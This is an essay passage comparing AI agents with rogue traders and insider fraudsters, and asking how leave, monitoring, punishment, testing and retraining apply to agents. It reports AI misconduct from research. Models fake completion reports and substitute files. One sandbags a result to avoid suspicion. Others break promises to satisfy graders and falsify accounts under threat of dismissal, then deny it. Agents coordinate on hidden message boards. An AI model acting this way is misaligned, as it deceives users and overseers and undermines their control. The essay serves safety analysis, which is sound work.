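Enforced leave works because the person who takes over sees the records and has no wish to continue the scheme. A fresh copy of the same model, though, has the same training and may do the same thing again if it receives the same task and meets the same obstacles. After OpenAI wiped the agents' messages in July 2026, new agents had another message board within days. Clearing an agent's memory can also remove evidence of what it was doing. Enforced leave therefore helps the host mainly when a person or a different model takes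 over and someone keeps the old records.

### Speed and number

On 1 August 2012 the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a software fault that lasted about 45 minutes. The American market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), described the cause in its order against the firm, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight was installing new software on eight servers that sent customers' orders to the exchanges, and a technician missed one. That server still held a function Knight had stopped using in 2003, and a signal meant for the new software switched that function on.

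The old function had once counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped when it had filled a customer's order. Knight moved the counter elsewhere in 2005 and did not test the function again, so the server kept sending orders after customers' orders had been filled. It made 4 million trades in 154 stocks in response to 212 customer orders. Knight ended up with unwanted holdings of about $3.5 billion in some stocks and short positions of about $3.15 billion in others.

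Nobody intended this or tried to hide it. Before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails that referred to the fault, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. Once trading began, senior staff saw an enormous position building up in an account whose $2 million limit was not linked to an automatic stop. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which activated the old function on those as well. The SEC (2013) later announced that Knight had agreed to pay a $12 million penalty.

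Knight lost about $10 million a minute, much faster than any of the rogue traders did. Daily or monthly checks are too slow for a system like Knight's. If a trader makes 100 trades a day and his firm checks them every evening, he can make at most 100 bad trades between checks. An agent that makes 100 trades a minute around the clock could make 144,000. To limit the agent to 100 bad trades between checks, the firm would have to check every minute, which only another automated system could do.

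Speed helps an agent do damage but does little to help it hide. Knight's staff saw the position almost immediately, though they did not understand it. An agent that drained a company in an hour would hardly be comparable to Crundwell, whose fraud lasted partly because it grew slowly. Knight's system was also a fixed program that could not adapt to what staff did. The case shows how fast automated losses can grow, but it is not evidence of whether an agent would choose to cause them.

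Knight had received a smaller warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million because one of its desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise. It fixed that problem without asking whether other systems could send bad orders. OpenAI's repairs in early July 2026 were similarly narrow.

Copies of an AI system can share discoveries and divide up work, as the agents in the July incident did, whereas a rogue trader can rarely recruit anyone without exposing himself. But each copy that takes part gives the host another chance to notice the scheme. Suppose each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance per day of giving the scheme away. One agent working alone would go undetected for 1,000 days on average, or almost three years. With 1,000 agents, the chance that none of them gives it away on the first day is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. This assumes that the agents' mistakes are independent and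 that staff understand what they see, which OpenAI's staff did not always do.

### Motive

The human insiders wanted money, status or a way out of a loss. An agent has no salary or debts, and *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) attributes the insider risk to the agent's autonomy rather than to human intent. Autonomy explains how an agent could do harm without permission, but not why it would mislead anyone about that harm. If agents have nothing resembling a motive, they may never pursue deliberate long-term schemes, however much access they have.

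Training may give an AI system a substitute for a human motive. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, an automated grader scores the attempt, and training strengthens whatever led to a high score. Developers want the model to learn to do the task well, but it may instead learn to aim for a high score. The two are hard to tell apart because they produce the same behavior whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

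*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, describes a way to separate them. The researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of computer code and users preferred another. The other copy's documents reversed the preferences. If each copy writes code in the style it learned the grader prefers, the grader influences both copies more than users do. The styles differed only in matters of taste, such as single or double quotation marks, so that neither was better.

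Researchers tested four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training, using documents that set the grader against another authority. Over 14 sets of coding tasks, the later versions sided with the grader more than the earlier ones did, whether the other authority was users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. When the documents instead set two of those other authorities against each other, the versions differed much less in which one they favored. This suggests that training made the model more sensitive to graders in particular, and not to authority in general.

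A second experiment was about honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish its task.

| What the documents said the grader rewards | Early version broke its promise | Late version broke its promise |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Honesty | 24% | 9% |

In each case, the documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite. The late version broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so it seems to have behaved by default as if the grader rewarded finished tasks. Documents saying that the grader rewarded honesty made it much more honest.

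The evidence comes from one training run of one family of models, mostly on short tasks, and OpenAI did not release these versions. The documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways. Both sets of documents made the early version break promises much less often, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty. But this effect doesn't easily explain why the gap between the two sets was so much larger in the late version.

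Højmark and colleagues also mention an episode from Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos that closely resembles Kerviel's concealment of his suspiciously large profits. The model had gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

### Is hiding a failure like Leeson or like theft?

Many agents hide failures even when nobody threatens them or offers them a reward. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, gave 11 models ordinary tasks that they could not complete, for instance because a file-opening tool was broken. With the broken tool, GPT-4.1 failed to mention the problem in 27.5% of cases and Kimi-k2 in 97.5%. When a download was impossible, some agents wrote a file themselves and passed it off as the one the user had requested. Requiring a particular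 form of answer, such as a choice from a list, left little room to admit failure and made hiding it more common.

Pressure from evaluation makes AI agents more deceptive. *DecepEval* (2026) compared agents in neutral conditions with agents that had an incentive to look successful, and found more deception with the incentive in all three types of task it tested. In one case, an agent could not reach the system where it was supposed to cancel some login credentials. It recognised that it did not know whether they were still valid, but reported that it had finished the job.

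Zhang and colleagues describe an agent that could not forward a printable return label because the file was unreadable. It made a text file with the same name, sent that instead and told the user that it had sent the label. This resembles Leeson's fraud more than theft, because the agent took nothing for itself. It created a false record to make a failure look like success, as Leeson did when he invented an options deal to fill a hole in his accounts. The employer's measure of success mattered in both cases. Barings rewarded the profits Leeson reported, and the agent got a higher score for completing the task than an agent that admitted the problem.

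AI agents resemble rogue traders less after the first false report. Leeson's hidden loss stayed in account 88888, required cash every day and gave him a reason to take larger risks. Most agents finish a task and move on, with no loss to recover. The Macy's employee who kept understating delivery costs to hide an earlier mistake may be a closer match, because that concealment grew without any gambling. An agent could get into a similar position if it managed the same accounts month after month and had to keep each new report consistent with the last false one.

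Some false reports may not be attempts to conceal anything. Martin and Mercer argue that language models neither know nor care whether what they produce is true, and a model may report a planned action as if it had carried it out. That could explain many of the failures that Guo and colleagues counted. It fits the promise experiment less well, because unintended errors should not depend so heavily on what the model has learned about its grader.

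AI agents may also have other motives. In *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish agents that break rules to stay in operation from agents that break them out of loyalty to a particular user. A loyal agent might disable a warning to hide an error for its user, and would resemble an overzealous assistant more than a rogue trader. Most of the ten models they tested misbehaved in more than 65% of runs. That rate is a poor guide to behaviour in ordinary work, because the researchers had another model rewrite each dilemma until it was severe enough, and half of the available actions were harmful.

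An AI system with a motive like Leeson's would generally be better for its host than one with a thief's. An agent that only wants a good score has no reason to accumulate money or computing power once it has passed, and the host decides what earns the score. But Højmark and colleagues point out that a model might also please its grader to protect some other aim, for example by avoiding retraining. Their method cannot distinguish such a model from one that values the score for its own sake. Even a model that cares only about its score might, in the extreme case, try to take control of the grading.

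### Punishment

Fear of prison or dismissal deters some people from fraud, but it also gave Leeson and Iguchi a reason to keep hiding their losses. An AI agent cannot go to prison, and the law has not settled who should be responsible for what it does. A company can threaten to shut an agent down, but one experiment suggests that the threat could make matters worse.

In *Survive at All Costs*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) had four models each act as the financial manager of a simulated company. Each model read the company's accounts one year at a time for five years and reported each year's results to the board. The instructions said that repeated losses would lead to the agent's dismissal and that it might not be fully monitored. The researchers ran the simulation five times with each model, producing 20 reports for each year.

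| Year | Company's actual result | Reports with a false profit | Runs in which the agent overwrote the accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Profit | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| 2021 | Profit | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| 2022 | Loss | 7 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| 2023 | Loss | 10 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| 2024 | Loss | 14 of 20 | 9 of 20 |

When the researchers later asked about the changes, three of the four models denied having altered the accounts, even when shown evidence. Of all the experiments, this one is closest to Leeson's situation. As in his case, false reports became more common as the losses continued. But it used models from 2025, and newer ones may behave better. The agents also faced the same threat in the profitable years, so these results cannot separate the effect of the threat from that of having bad news to report.

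Martin and Mercer list decommissioning as the AI equivalent of disciplinary measures. Decommissioning stops the agent, but it can deter only an agent whose behaviour depends on whether it expects to stay in use, and such an agent would also have a reason to conceal its failures. Threats are therefore a poor substitute for making it easy to admit a problem. This difference from human discipline mostly favours the agent.

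### Testing, retraining and replacement

The host firm's greatest advantage is its power over the AI agent, which it can test quickly and often. Martin and Mercer estimate that a company with enough resources could evaluate a language model in a day, while judging a person's trustworthiness takes far longer. Most known human insiders turned against their employers only after joining, so a job interview could not have revealed the problem. An AI agent may already be prone to behave badly when it leaves training, so tests before deployment can reveal more than an interview would.

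*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) takes the opposite view, calling the analogy with human insiders "precise". It holds that no test before deployment can detect this kind of misaligned agent, which by definition behaves well in tests and misbehaves only afterwards. The conclusion follows from the definition, but it doesn't show how many real agents fit that definition. Many do not. Developers have found plenty of misbehaviour in tests, including most of the examples in this comparison.

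Models may behave well only when they recognise a test. When given a choice between users and a grader, some of the o3 versions recognised that it was probably a test and reasoned about which answer the testers wanted. Job candidates also behave well at interviews, but they cannot practise on millions of them, as models can on tests.

Retraining has no real human equivalent, because a bank can send a trader on a course or dismiss him but cannot directly change his habits. Højmark and colleagues doubt that retraining always changes a model's habits in the way developers intend. If a model behaves badly because it expects a reward, training against that behaviour may teach it only that the reward has changed in that setting. They cite earlier work in which training against scheming carried over less well to new situations when the model was more aware of its graders. They present this as preliminary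 support, which is a reason to check the results of retraining in new situations but not to abandon it.

Replacement is simpler, and it can work even when the company does not understand why an agent misbehaved. Barings could have stopped Leeson at any time by giving his job to someone else. A company that replaces an AI agent has to stop every copy doing the same work. It also has to make sure the replacement does not share the cause of the misbehavior, because a newer model trained with a similar grader may have learned the same habit.
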